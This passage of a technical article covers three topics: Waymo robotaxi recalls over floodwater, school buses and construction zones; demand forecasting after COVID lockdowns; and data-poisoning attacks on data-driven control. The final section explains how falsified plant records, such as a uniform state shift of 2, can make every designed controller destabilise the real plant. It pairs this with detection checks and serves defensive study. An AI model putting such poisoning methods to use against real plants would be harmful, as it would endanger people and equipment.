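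Waymo's later changes suggest that detection also needed work. When Waymo resumed rides in San Antonio in September, it had updated the software to detect floodwater better and to adjust the car's route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

Another Waymo recall that summer covered cars that had driven into closed construction zones on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company itself distinguished two causes, which could occur separately or together: the car failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

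### Restricting the operating conditions

On the day of the accident, before it had repaired the software, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to stop them from driving at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. Most of the fleet stayed in service during the recall. A spokesperson told Local News Matters (2026) that Waymo had no customers to notify because it owns all the cars.

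An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it may drive. Waymo classifies its system as Level 4 on the scale of the engineering society SAE International, which means it does all the driving without a person ready to take over, but only within specified areas or conditions. The domain also has legal force. Waymo told California's public utilities regulator in *Advice Letter 0004* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved an expansion of the company's domain in November 2025.

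Narrowing the domain deals with distribution shift by keeping the car away from unfamiliar conditions. It can be done in hours, and it works even if nobody yet knows which component failed. But it does not change how the car responds to water, so the protection depends on recognising the risk before a car reaches it. A fleet that stays parked in every storm also records no flooded roads, so Waymo has to get that training data from test drives or simulations.

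On 20 April, two flash flood warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. A limit on driving tied to such warnings could have kept the car off the road.

A month later, on the afternoon of 20 May, one Atlanta weather station recorded 4.27 inches of rain in two hours (AccuWeather, *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month*, 2026). An empty Waymo got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's other triggers took effect, Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). When The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) asked how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main, Waymo did not answer.

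One of the newspaper's reporters, Rachael Knudsen, was riding in another Waymo that afternoon. In an interview quoted by The Washington Times (2026), she said the car got past one pool of water but slowed less than she expected as it approached a second, and hit the water. Her description resembles the defect in the recall, but a passenger's impression cannot establish what the software detected.

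Waymo then began to act on forecasts, suspending service in Austin, Dallas and Houston on 22 May before storms arrived. San Antonio had been without service since late April. Waymo resumed service in Atlanta after about a week. It resumed service in San Antonio in September and opened it to everyone on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

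In San Francisco, a car made the opposite error. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes how a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on the morning of 18 November and blocked one of the few passable lanes. In the calculation above, a lower threshold prevents cars from driving into deep water but makes them stop more often at shallow water. Only a better estimate of p can reduce both errors. The incident does not show that Waymo had lowered a threshold, because Oak Street is a city street and the recall concerned faster roads, so a car might have stopped there before the recall too.

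Another Waymo was disabled on a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard that morning, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. The company had followed the storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend service until about 11 a.m. It acted earlier for the next storm, stopping service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the forecast heavy rain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

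In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that the permanent remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo has since announced several software updates but has not made clear whether any of them is the permanent remedy.

### A shift from inside the software: stopped school buses

The cause of an earlier Waymo recall, of 3,067 vehicles in December 2025, is better documented. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Some Waymos stopped, or began to, and then drove on while the signals were still active.

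Waymo explained the cause of the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses. This feature had not caused the problem before a software release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as obstructing the school bus, and the car moved off to clear the way.

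The shift occurred inside the software, where one part began to receive different inputs from another, while the buses and their signals stayed the same. A new predictor may score better on recorded traffic and still make the car drive worse if the rule that uses its predictions was designed around the old predictor's output. As with the floods, Waymo did not say whether the predictor or the rule was learned.

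The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events, and the company rolled out a fix between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had received 12 citations for the behaviour but caused no collisions.

Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed its recent software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). This suspension would have been easier to define than one for flash floods, because schools publish their timetables.

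The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

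On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The January case involved a human mistake that the correction was not meant to prevent, so the timing alone does not prove that the original fault survived.

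### One defect in thousands of cars

Human drivers also enter floodwater and pass school buses. In the Austin incident, five other vehicles passed the same bus. But people differ in experience and caution, whereas cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same conditions.

Suppose a storm leaves 100 cars facing similar floods. If each driver independently has a 5 per cent chance of driving in, about five will do so, and rarely more than ten. Now suppose all 100 cars share one program, which has a 5 per cent chance of mishandling this kind of flood. The expected number is still five, but either all the cars drive in or none do. Real cases are less extreme because the water varies in depth, identical cars approach it differently, and human drivers often follow the car in front, so their errors are not fully independent.

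A larger fleet also meets rare conditions more often. Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*. At that rate, the fleet would meet a situation that occurs once in a million miles about twice a week. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet it about once in a century.

An average safety record can hide such a defect. Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. That could be true even if the cars had a serious fault on flooded roads, because miles on those roads are too small a part of the total to change the average much.

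Shared software also has an advantage, because one accident can lead to a correction in every car. Waymo applied its flood limits to the whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio accident, which no authority could do with thousands of human drivers. But if a correction is incomplete, every car has the same remaining fault. After the construction-zone recall, Waymo updated its software and announced on 30 July that its cars would return to freeways (SFist, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, 2026). In November the California DMV barred the cars from the state's freeways after further incidents in construction zones, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide.

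Waymo then issued two more recalls, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for the cars' response to police officers directing traffic. Both covered its entire driverless fleet, which had grown to 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, so it again relied on limiting where the cars could drive.

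## Electricity-demand models after the 2020 lockdowns: outliers in the training record

A grid operator cannot suspend service in unfamiliar conditions the way Waymo could take its cars off the road when a storm approached. The grid can store little electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. Operators decide a day ahead which power stations to run, using a demand forecast that a model computes from the calendar, the weather and recent consumption. The model does not control the power stations itself, but a bad forecast leaves the operator with too much generation running or too little in reserve.

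In March 2020 governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home to slow the spread of COVID-19, and within days the models' inputs no longer predicted electricity demand as they had before. This distribution shift immediately caused large errors. It also created a slower problem, because data from the abnormal months entered the archives that engineers would use to fit their next models.

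### The first weeks

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020), Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude measured the lockdown's immediate effect on forecast accuracy. All three worked for EDF, the main French electricity supplier. They used the type of model EDF relies on, a generalized additive model, which adds separate curves for the effects of temperature, time of year and other inputs. They fitted one model for each half-hour of the day to national data from January 2012 to August 2019, then compared its forecasts with later demand. They used measured temperatures, so the errors do not include mistakes in the weather forecast.

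From September 2019 to 15 March 2020 the model's average error was 1.39 per cent of demand. It rose to 4.83 per cent in the following month, then fell to 3.12 per cent from 16 April to 7 June. At first the model forecast too much demand. Its inputs included demand one day and one week earlier, so it had recent data, but it combined them using patterns learned before the lockdown. Those patterns included how demand changes from one day of the week to the next, and during the lockdown every day resembled a Saturday.

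Operators did better by correcting their forecasts by hand. *Operating the Power Grid During a Pandemic* (Chen, Bryson and colleagues, 2022) reports that PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, would normally have expected a load of about 100,000 megawatts (MW) on Monday 16 March. Its staff lowered the forecast to about 94,500 MW, and the actual load was about 95,500 MW. The correction reduced the error from almost 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. In Italy, the grid operator's average error in March and April was 1.99 per cent, compared with 1.74 per cent a year earlier. The French figures show how a model performs without manual correction.

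The shift also changed over time. By January 2021, demand in New England was 1 to 2 per cent higher than the operator's model predicted, partly because of snow (ISO-NE, 2021). A permanent downward correction based on demand in spring 2020 would have increased that error.

### Forgetting old data

One way to keep up with such changes is to refit the model every day and give old records less weight. In exponential least squares, a record n days old has weight λⁿ, where λ, the forgetting factor, is slightly less than 1.

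Suppose demand has been 100 for three years, drops to 85 for sixty days and then returns to 100. The model is a weighted average of past demand.

| | No forgetting | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the abnormal days when they end | 5% | 45% | 95% |
| Estimate at that time (true value 85) | 99.2 | 93.2 | 85.7 |
| Weight of the abnormal days sixty days later | 5% | 25% | 4% |
| Estimate at that time (true value 100) | 99.3 | 96.3 | 99.3 |

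The shortest memory looks best here, but the example has no noise or seasons. With λ = 0.95, the average is as noisy as a plain average of 39 days, and a record from six months ago has about one ten-thousandth of the weight of today's. At the start of each winter, data from earlier winters would therefore have almost no effect on the model's forecasts.

Obst and colleagues avoided this by keeping the curves fitted to years of data and updating only a constant and one multiplier for each curve. They chose the forgetting factor that gave the smallest error in the last year of training data, before the pandemic, so the factor suited slow changes. In the first month of lockdown, the updates reduced the error only from 4.83 to 3.94 per cent.

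### Kalman filters

A Kalman filter also updates the model after each record, but it calculates how far to move from the uncertainty of the current estimate. For a single coefficient θ that multiplies an input fixed at 1, with y as the new measurement, the steps are:

1. gain K = P/(P + σ²)
2. new θ = θ + K(y − θ)
3. new P = P − KP + Q

P is the variance of the estimate, σ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and Q is the variance the engineer expects in the daily change in θ.

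If Q is zero, P starts at 1 and σ² is 1, the successive gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. After three years the gain is below one in a thousand, and the filter hardly reacts to new data. If Q is about 0.0026, the gain instead settles at 0.05, which has the same effect as a forgetting factor of 0.95. An engineer who knows that conditions have suddenly changed can also add a large amount to P on that date, which Obst and colleagues called a break. The estimate can then change a lot over the next few days.

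De Vilmarest and Goude later used the same methods to win a forecasting competition, which they describe in *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition on Post-covid Day-ahead Electricity Load* (2021). The task was to forecast hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead in an undisclosed metropolitan area with average consumption of 1.1 gigawatts. The test period ran from 18 January to 16 February 2021. The table compares the methods as applied to each study's generalized additive model, although the two models were not identical.

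| Updating method | France, 16 March–15 April 2020 | France, 16 April–7 June 2020 | Metropolitan area, early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.83% | 3.12% | 22.7 MW |
| Kalman, Q = 0 | 4.81% | 2.85% | 17.0 MW |
| Kalman, Q = 0, with break | 2.79% | 1.59% | 28.4 MW |
| Kalman, Q > 0 | 3.66% | 1.89% | 15.3 MW |
| Kalman, Q > 0, with break | 2.73% | 1.62% | 14.3 MW |

In France, a break followed by no further drift was among the best methods. In the competition it was the worst, and it also did worse than no updating for two of the other three types of model that de Vilmarest and Goude tried. The reason may be that the lockdown data kept too much weight after the lockdown ended. The filter adapts quickly after a break, but with Q at zero the gain then falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. In the one-coefficient example, a filter with a break on 1 March 2020 would still give March, April and May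 more than a quarter of the total weight in mid-January 2021. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the same setting improved a linear regression from 22.8 to 14.4 MW.

De Vilmarest and Goude got a better result, 12.4 MW, with a larger Q chosen using data from 2020 instead of the calmer years before. They note that this setting was not the best on earlier data. A large Q also makes the filter follow errors from a faulty meter, or readings that someone shifts gradually.

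### How hard the forecasts remained

*Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) reports that 37 teams entered the test period and 20 finished. Only nine did significantly better than a benchmark that repeated the demand of the most recent complete day of the same type. All the teams used data from recent days to retrain or update their models. The thirty-day test was too short to separate the teams in fourth and fifth place, but the winners' lead was statistically clear.

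Even the winners would have been more accurate if they had kept their first procedure. They changed it several times during the month in response to the latest errors, and finished with an average error of 10.84 MW instead of 10.51 MW. PJM's manual correction in March 2020 responded to a known cause, whereas many of these changes responded to a few days or weeks of results.

### Whether to delete the abnormal months

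Engineers usually fit demand models to three to five years of data, according to Obst and colleagues. Two months of lockdown barely change an average over that whole period, but they can be a large part of the data for one season. For example, if a model estimates the effect of April by averaging three Aprils, and demand in one of them was 15 per cent below normal, its next April forecast will be 5 per cent too low.

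PJM (2020) said that for its 2021 long-term forecast it could add variables to the model to absorb the effect of the pandemic, leave out the demand data from the period, or do nothing. For its near-term forecasts, PJM was trying to stop the algorithm from using pandemic data at all, according to RTO Insider's *PJM Staff Ponder Pandemic Effect on Load Forecast*.

Deleting the lockdown data would have removed real information. *2021 Preliminary PJM Load Forecast* (Gledhill, 2020) distinguished two effects of the pandemic on PJM's demand. The weaker economy lowered demand, but people's changed habits made it more sensitive to the weather, which raised it when buildings needed heating or cooling. A planner who expected more people to work from home would want to keep the second effect.

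The effect also varied by place. New York's grid operator, NYISO, found that demand in New York City in the summer of 2020 was lower at every temperature, while in several zones north of the city it rose more steeply on hot, humid days. NYISO (2021) fitted one model to 2020 alone and another to 2018 through 2020. Few days in 2020 were hotter than the conditions planners design for, so the model fitted to that year alone was based on little data from the days when the grid is under most strain.

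Adding a variable for lockdown keeps the data and lets the model fit a separate effect. But a yes-or-no variable can't distinguish between levels of restriction, and *Navigating Out-of-Distribution Electricity Load Forecasting during COVID-19* (2023) explains that Melbourne's restrictions went through several. Someone must also supply the variable's value for the day being forecast.

A correct record can also mislead a model that uses it as an input. In the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude noticed that demand on 5 February had been unusually low in each of the previous three years, perhaps because of a holiday. They lowered their forecast for that day, by about 3.8 per cent at midday. A week later they adjusted the recorded demand for 5 February before giving it to their models, which would otherwise have used that day's unusually low demand to forecast an ordinary Friday.

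### One record against ninety-nine

No single lockdown day was extreme enough to dominate a model. A broken sensor can do much more damage, as the stuck reading did to the reactor estimate in the first section. Take that reactor without its controller, so that x(t+1) = ax(t), and suppose the true value of a is 1.2. The engineer has 99 correct pairs, each with x = 1 and a next value of 1.2, and one faulty pair, in which the sensor read 20 and then 0. Least squares gives

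a = (99 × 1 × 1.2 + 20 × 0)/(99 × 1² + 20²) = 118.8/499 ≈ 0.24.

The faulty pair carries 400/499 of the weight, or 80 per cent. According to the fitted model, any deviation shrinks by about three-quarters at each step, so the engineer could conclude that the reactor needs no controller. In reality, an uncorrected deviation grows 38-fold in twenty steps.

The least-absolute-deviations method minimizes the sum of the errors' sizes instead of their squares. Here that sum is

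99|1.2 − a| + 20|a|.

If the engineer lowers a from 1.2 by a small amount h, the 99 correct pairs add 99h to the sum and the faulty pair removes only 20h. So the sum is smallest when a is exactly 1.2.

Five copies of the faulty pair would overcome this protection. Lowering a by h would then remove 100h of error and add only 99h, so the estimate would jump to 0, although fewer than one record in twenty would be wrong. A single faulty pair of 101 and 0 would have the same effect. The engineer could instead divide each next value by its x and take the median of the ratios, which stays at 1.2 until half the ratios are wrong. But that method gives records with a very small x as much influence as any other, even though noise can exceed the signal in them.

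She also can't always find the faulty record by looking for the largest error. If the faulty pair is 100 and 0, least squares gives a ≈ 0.012, and the model misses the faulty record by 1.18 and every correct one by 1.19. A routine that deletes the records with the largest errors would start with the correct ones. An intruder who could write to the archive would have good reason to choose such a pair.

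### What the theorems assume

Recent theorems give conditions for recovering a dynamical system from bad data. Kim and Lavaei (2024), in *Prevailing against Adversarial Noncentral Disturbances*, study linear systems with disturbances that need not average zero, for which ordinary least squares fails. They prove that a method based on absolute errors recovers the system exactly in finite time if the probability of an attack at any moment is below one half and the attacks, on average, push the system in every direction. The attacks can otherwise have any distribution, including one with very large values.

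A limit of one half does not contradict the reactor example, where five bad records among 104 were enough. Kim and Lavaei's disturbances act on the plant itself, while the reactor's faulty pair is a false measurement. If a real disturbance pushes the reactor to 20, its next value is 24 unless another disturbance intervenes. The pair of 20 and 24 is correct, and its large x makes it especially informative. Their theorem would therefore suit a plant with sudden disturbances and accurate sensors better than one with a sensor that sticks.

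*Outlier-Robust Linear System Identification Under Heavy-tailed Noise* (2025) allows an adversary to alter some of the records arbitrarily. The data consist of N separate runs of the plant, of which the adversary can corrupt a fraction η. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated system is at most

C·d^(3/2)·[√(log(1/δ)/(Ng)) + √(η/g)].

Here d is the number of state variables, C is a constant and g measures how strongly the runs excite the system in its least excited direction. More runs reduce the first term but not the second, which is 0.1/√g if 1 per cent of the runs are corrupt. Only better excitation or cleaner data can reduce the second term. The theorem also requires η to be below a limit that shrinks with the square of d. The noise can be heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than under a normal distribution.

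An electricity grid does not fit these assumptions well, because it has one continuous history rather than many separate runs, and a lockdown affects every day for weeks. Which days a robust method treats as outliers can therefore depend on the length of the training record. Lockdown days are a small minority of a five-year record, but they may be the majority of a record that covers only the last two months, and the method would then treat them as normal and the ordinary days as outliers.

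*Exact Recovery of Chaotic Systems from Highly Corrupted Data* (2016) tested a method for recovering equations whose general form is known. The test data came from simulations of the Lorenz and Rössler systems, two standard examples of chaos, with between about 10 and 40 per cent of the data corrupted. In one pair of tests, the method located every outlier and recovered the coefficients to within 0.05 per cent. Locating outliers is useful in itself because an engineer can check each one before deciding whether to delete it.

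### Correct records that look like faults

Filtering can bias the remaining data, even in theory. *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026) assumes that at least half of the data are free of attacks and uses a threshold to discard suspicious records. The threshold may also discard clean records, and the noise in the remaining records may no longer average zero. Suppose that the noise is −1 nine times in ten and +9 the rest of the time, so that its average is zero. A filter that removes every deviation larger than 5 would discard only genuine records and leave noise that averages −1.

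The reactor's strange pair could also be genuine. Perhaps the temperature reached 20 degrees above its target and an emergency cooling system brought it back to the target. Least absolute deviations would still give 1.2, which is right for small deviations, but the model would leave out the cooling system. Least squares would give 0.24, which is wrong for both small and large deviations. The engineer cannot tell from the numbers alone whether the record is false or the model is too simple, and needs other evidence, such as a second sensor or the operators' log.

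The first day of a lockdown presents the same difficulty, because a sudden drop in recorded demand could also come from a metering fault. A robust method might ignore a real drop, while a fast-adapting one would adjust to the drop whatever its cause. PJM's staff knew from sources other than the demand data that businesses were closing.

Records from unusual conditions can be the most useful ones when those conditions occur. Italy's lockdown began a week before France's, so Obst and colleagues adjusted a model to the Italian data and transferred the changes, scaled for country size, to the French model. On 16 and 17 March this gave a root-mean-square error of 1,984 MW, against 3,005 MW for the unadjusted model and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with drift and a break, which had hardly any French lockdown data to learn from yet. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021)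 added weekends from before the stay-at-home orders to the training data as a substitute for the missing lockdown data, which made the forecasts more accurate when the pandemic began.

Melbourne went into a second lockdown in August 2020, little more than two months after its first ended. A forecaster there who had deleted the first lockdown's data as anomalous would have had no local example of lockdown demand when the second began.

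A forecaster can keep such data without always giving them a large weight. Obst and colleagues combined twelve forecasts, weighting each by its recent performance. One treated every day as a Saturday. In the first month it was the worst individual forecast, with an error of 6.09 per cent, but it forecast too little demand while most of the others forecast too much, so including it reduced the combined error from 3.01 to 2.54 per cent. In the following weeks, when the other models had adapted, including it raised the combined error from 1.44 to 1.49 per cent.

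## Controllers computed from falsified plant records

An intruder with access to a plant's archive can deliberately distort the records, as lockdowns and stuck sensors do by accident. Control engineers have studied this threat mainly for direct data-driven control, in which a computer calculates the controller from logged inputs and measurements without first fitting a model of the plant. Russo and Proutiere (2021) published what they believed was the first analysis in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods (Extended version)*. They and later researchers drew their evidence from theorems and simulations, not from attacks on working plants.

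### From records to a gain

The reactor from the first section, x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t), can illustrate the method. Suppose the engineer doesn't know the figure 1.2 and has two records:

| x | u | Next x |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1.2 | −1 | 0.44 |

Because the reactor is linear, any weighted sum of its records is also a possible record. She multiplies the first record by 0.16 and the second by 0.7, then adds them to get x = 1, u = −0.7 and a next x of 0.5. So if she always sets u to −0.7x, the deviation will halve at every step. This is the best of the three controllers in the first section, and she has found it without calculating the 1.2.

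For a larger plant, the computer arranges the recorded states, inputs and next states in matrices X, U and X⁺. It then looks for a matrix of weights G such that XG is the identity matrix and the controlled plant is stable. The gain for the rule u = Kx is K = UG, and the matrix X⁺G describes how the controlled plant's state changes from one step to the next. If the inputs were persistently exciting, every possible gain can be obtained from some G for which XG is the identity.

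In virtual reference feedback tuning, an older direct method, the designer specifies how the control loop should respond. The method calculates the target that would have produced the recorded outputs if the loop had responded that way. It then uses least squares to fit a controller that turns the gap between that target and the recorded output into the recorded input. Engineers have used the method for wastewater treatment, drones and fuel cells.

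### The check that a model provides

At the Victoria sugar mill, the fitted models showed that the engineers were wrong about the flap. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the modelling step gives engineers a natural opportunity to find inconsistencies in their data. A direct method skips that step and produces only a gain. An engineer may know whether a reactor should heat up or cool down by itself, but will find it much harder to judge whether a gain of 0.3 is plausible.

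If the data identify the plant, she can restore the check with little extra work by fitting a model to the same records and inspecting it, even if she doesn't use it for the design. But van Waarde and colleagues proved that some control problems can be solved with data too poor to identify the plant, and then there is no single model to inspect. Modelling also gives no protection if one program fits the model and passes it to another without anyone looking at it.

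### Small changes to the record

Russo and Proutiere simulated a flexible transmission, a standard test plant, and used virtual reference feedback tuning to compute its controller from 512 records. The input was a short pulse in one experiment and random in the other. Their simulated attacker knew the design method but not the plant, and could alter the recorded inputs and outputs up to a limit. In the table, a change of 10 per cent means that the root of the summed squares of the alterations is at most 10 per cent of the same quantity for the original record. The last two columns give the share of 512 simulations in which the resulting loop was unstable.

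| Limit for inputs | Limit for outputs | Pulse experiment | Random experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 13.9% | 34.4% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 0.8% | 75.2% |
| 20% | 1% | 47.1% | 0% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 1.6% | 88.9% |

The pulse results are erratic, perhaps because the attacker was trying to make the controller fit the clean data badly, and a poor fit does not always make the loop unstable. Random noise in the input record, even at the 20 per cent limit, did little harm. The damage came from how the attacker chose the changes, so a method that tolerates ordinary noise may still fail on falsified data.

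Hardly any loop became unstable when the attacker changed only the outputs. Russo and Proutiere therefore recommend strict checks on the input record. These checks should be practical because the engineer chose the inputs and can keep her own copy of them.

It is less clear whether informative data protect the designer. Russo and Proutiere prove an upper limit on how far an alteration of a given size can move the controller's parameters, and the limit is lower when the experiment excites the plant more. Yet with the larger changes to the recorded outputs, the random experiment produced far more unstable loops than the pulse, even though it excited the plant more. Russo and Proutiere leave open whether informative data can help an attacker.

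They also attacked a controller computed from weighted records, as in the reactor example. The plant was a simulated batch reactor with four state variables and two inputs. Very small changes to the input record could make the loop unstable, and the changes needed were smaller with 50 records than with 15. They judged this method somewhat less robust than virtual reference feedback tuning.

In *Data-Driven Control and Data-Poisoning attacks in Buildings*, Russo, Molinari and Proutiere (2021) applied the same kind of attack to the heating in a digital replica of an apartment. The real apartment is in the KTH Live-In Lab, a residential building on a university campus in Stockholm. The controller adjusted the flow of warm air to hold the living room at 21 °C, using a reading every nine minutes. They computed 50 controllers in each of four settings and tested each over two simulated weeks with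 one occupant. With clean records, the typical error ranged from 0.08 to 0.70 degrees across the four settings.

Falsified records made the temperature control substantially worse. Control was most vulnerable in an experiment where the random commands often fell outside the range the ventilation could deliver, so the system cut them off at zero or full flow. Controllers computed from 100 readings seemed to withstand the attack better than those computed from 1,000, possibly because the attacker could alter every reading and so could make more changes to the larger set. In an apartment the likely result is discomfort and wasted energy, but Russo and colleagues think it realistic that attackers could hijack building sensors.

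### A shift that no stabilising gain survives

These attackers knew how the designer would compute the controller, and their success varied between simulations. Digge and colleagues prove a stronger result for an attacker who knows neither the plant nor the design method. The attacker replaces the stored record of the states but leaves the inputs unchanged, because the designer might notice a change to signals she chose. The theorem assumes only that the designer will use a rule u = Kx that stabilises the plant described by the record.

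Let the real plant be x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), where A and B are matrices. The falsified record describes an apparent plant with the same B but with A + δI in place of A, where I is the identity matrix and δ is a number the attacker picks. If δ is at least 2 or at most −2, every gain that stabilises the apparent plant makes the real one unstable.

With δ = −2, the reactor 1.2x + u looks like −0.8x + u. The designer might choose u = 0.3x and expect a loop factor of −0.5, so that the deviation halves at each step while changing sign. The real factor is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, and the deviation grows 58-fold in ten steps. Other designs fail too:

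| Rule | Expected factor | Real factor | Real growth in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 0 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 6-fold |
| u = 0.3x | −0.5 | 1.5 | 58-fold |
| u = 0.8x | 0 | 2.0 | 1,024-fold |

The rule in the last row would be ideal for the apparent plant, where it should remove any deviation in one step, but it is the worst of the three on the real plant. The designer might also conclude from the record that the reactor settles without help and omit the controller, which is the case shown in the first row.

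If the designer expects a factor f, the actual factor is f − δ, which is f + 2 here. A stabilising design has f between −1 and 1, so the actual factor lies between 1 and 3. A plant with several state variables has several such factors, which are the eigenvalues of the controlled plant and may be complex. Each actual eigenvalue equals the apparent one minus δ. The apparent one has a magnitude below 1, so the actual one has a magnitude above |δ| − 1, which is at least 1. Every mode of the actual plant therefore grows, although one growing mode would be enough to make it unstable.

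A designer who first fits a model to the falsified record by least squares gets a coefficient of −0.8 and designs the same harmful controller. But she can check the coefficient before using it. It means that a reactor 10 degrees too hot will be 8 degrees too cold one step later without any cooling, which is absurd for a reaction that speeds up as it gets hotter.

### Why smaller shifts give no guarantee

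With δ = −1, the reactor appears to follow 0.2x + u. A rule u = Kx stabilises the apparent plant if K lies between −1.2 and 0.8, and the real plant if K lies between −2.2 and −0.2. Gains between −1.2 and −0.2 stabilise both. A designer who chose u = −0.7x would expect a factor of −0.5 and get 0.5, which shrinks x at the same rate. If she applied no control because the apparent factor of 0.2 is stable, the real factor would be 1.2 and x would grow.

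Both ranges are two units wide, and the falsification shifts one relative to the other by |δ|, so they no longer overlap when |δ| reaches 2. Digge and colleagues prove the same for larger plants. For any uniform shift smaller than 2, some gain stabilises both the apparent and the real plant, so the attacker can't be sure of success without knowing which gain the designer will choose.

Even a small shift can do harm, as when the stuck reading in the first section shifted the estimate by less than 0.1 and made the loop unstable. If the engineer had aimed for a factor of zero instead of 0.95, the real factor would have been 0.095. On this reactor, a designer who aims for zero can tolerate any shift smaller than 1. A wide stability margin therefore protects against small falsifications as well as accidents, but not against a shift of 2.

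Digge and colleagues also suggest that an attacker who could estimate the plant's most vulnerable directions might destabilise it with a much smaller shift only in those directions, but they leave this for future research.

### How visible the false record is

Digge and colleagues tested their theorem on a simulation of the same batch reactor that Russo and Proutiere used, with a record of 15 steps and δ = −2. The design software reported that it had found a stabilising controller, but the states diverged exponentially when that controller ran on the simulated reactor. The result was the same when they added random measurement errors of up to 0.05, although the theorem assumes data without noise. It also assumes a linear plant with a sensor for every state variable, and an attacker who can rewrite the whole stored record of the states.

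The false states were easy to notice. They moved away from the true ones within a few steps and then grew exponentially. The shift itself causes this growth, because one mode of the apparent plant grows by a factor of about 1.6 per step, or roughly a thousandfold over 15 steps. An engineer who plotted the record would probably ask why a short test with modest inputs had produced such large values.

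Any plant that is stable without control will look unstable after a shift of 2 or more, by the same arithmetic as in the theorem with K set to zero. Anyone who knows that the plant normally settles by itself would therefore have reason to distrust a record in which it runs away. The runaway growth appears only in a continuous record, because separate one-step tests each start afresh.

When a plant is unstable without control, the false record can show smaller deviations than the true one. If the scalar reactor starts one degree too hot and nobody intervenes, its true deviations are 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 degrees, while the apparent plant would give −0.8, 0.64 and −0.51. The false figures would not trigger an alarm for extreme values, but an operator would find them hard to believe because the reactor would seem to switch between too hot and too cold at every reading.

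The attacker in this theorem alters only stored data, so the live sensors still show what the new controller does. With u = 0.3x, the designer expects a deviation of 1 to become −0.5 at the next step, but the thermometer shows a deviation of 1.5. A trial within tight temperature limits, with the old controller ready to take over, would probably expose the fault. Without such a trial, the operators would discover it only when the reactor was already overheating.

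### Statistical tests

An attacker might choose changes that attract less attention but don't guarantee instability. In *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems*, Russo (2022) studied which tests could detect them. Many direct methods depend on a least-squares estimate, even when the designer never looks at it, so he examined how falsification changes that estimate and its residuals.

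One test checks whether the recorded inputs help to predict the recorded states. In Russo's example, the plant's next state is 0.7x + 0.5u plus noise, where x is the current state and u is the input. The attacker has replaced the recorded inputs with unrelated random numbers from the same distribution. These look normal on their own, but the estimated effect of u falls towards zero. With 1,000 records, the test statistic is about 233 for the true data and 0.15 for the false data, so the test easily separates them.

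Other tests use the residuals, the differences between the recorded states and the fitted model's predictions. If the attacker's changes are independent of the plant's noise, they can only make the residuals larger on average. A designer who knows roughly how noisy the plant is can therefore check whether the residuals are too large. In unaltered records, successive residuals should also be uncorrelated. Each state appears in two successive records, as the outcome of one and the start of the next, so a false value affects both residuals and can make them correlated.

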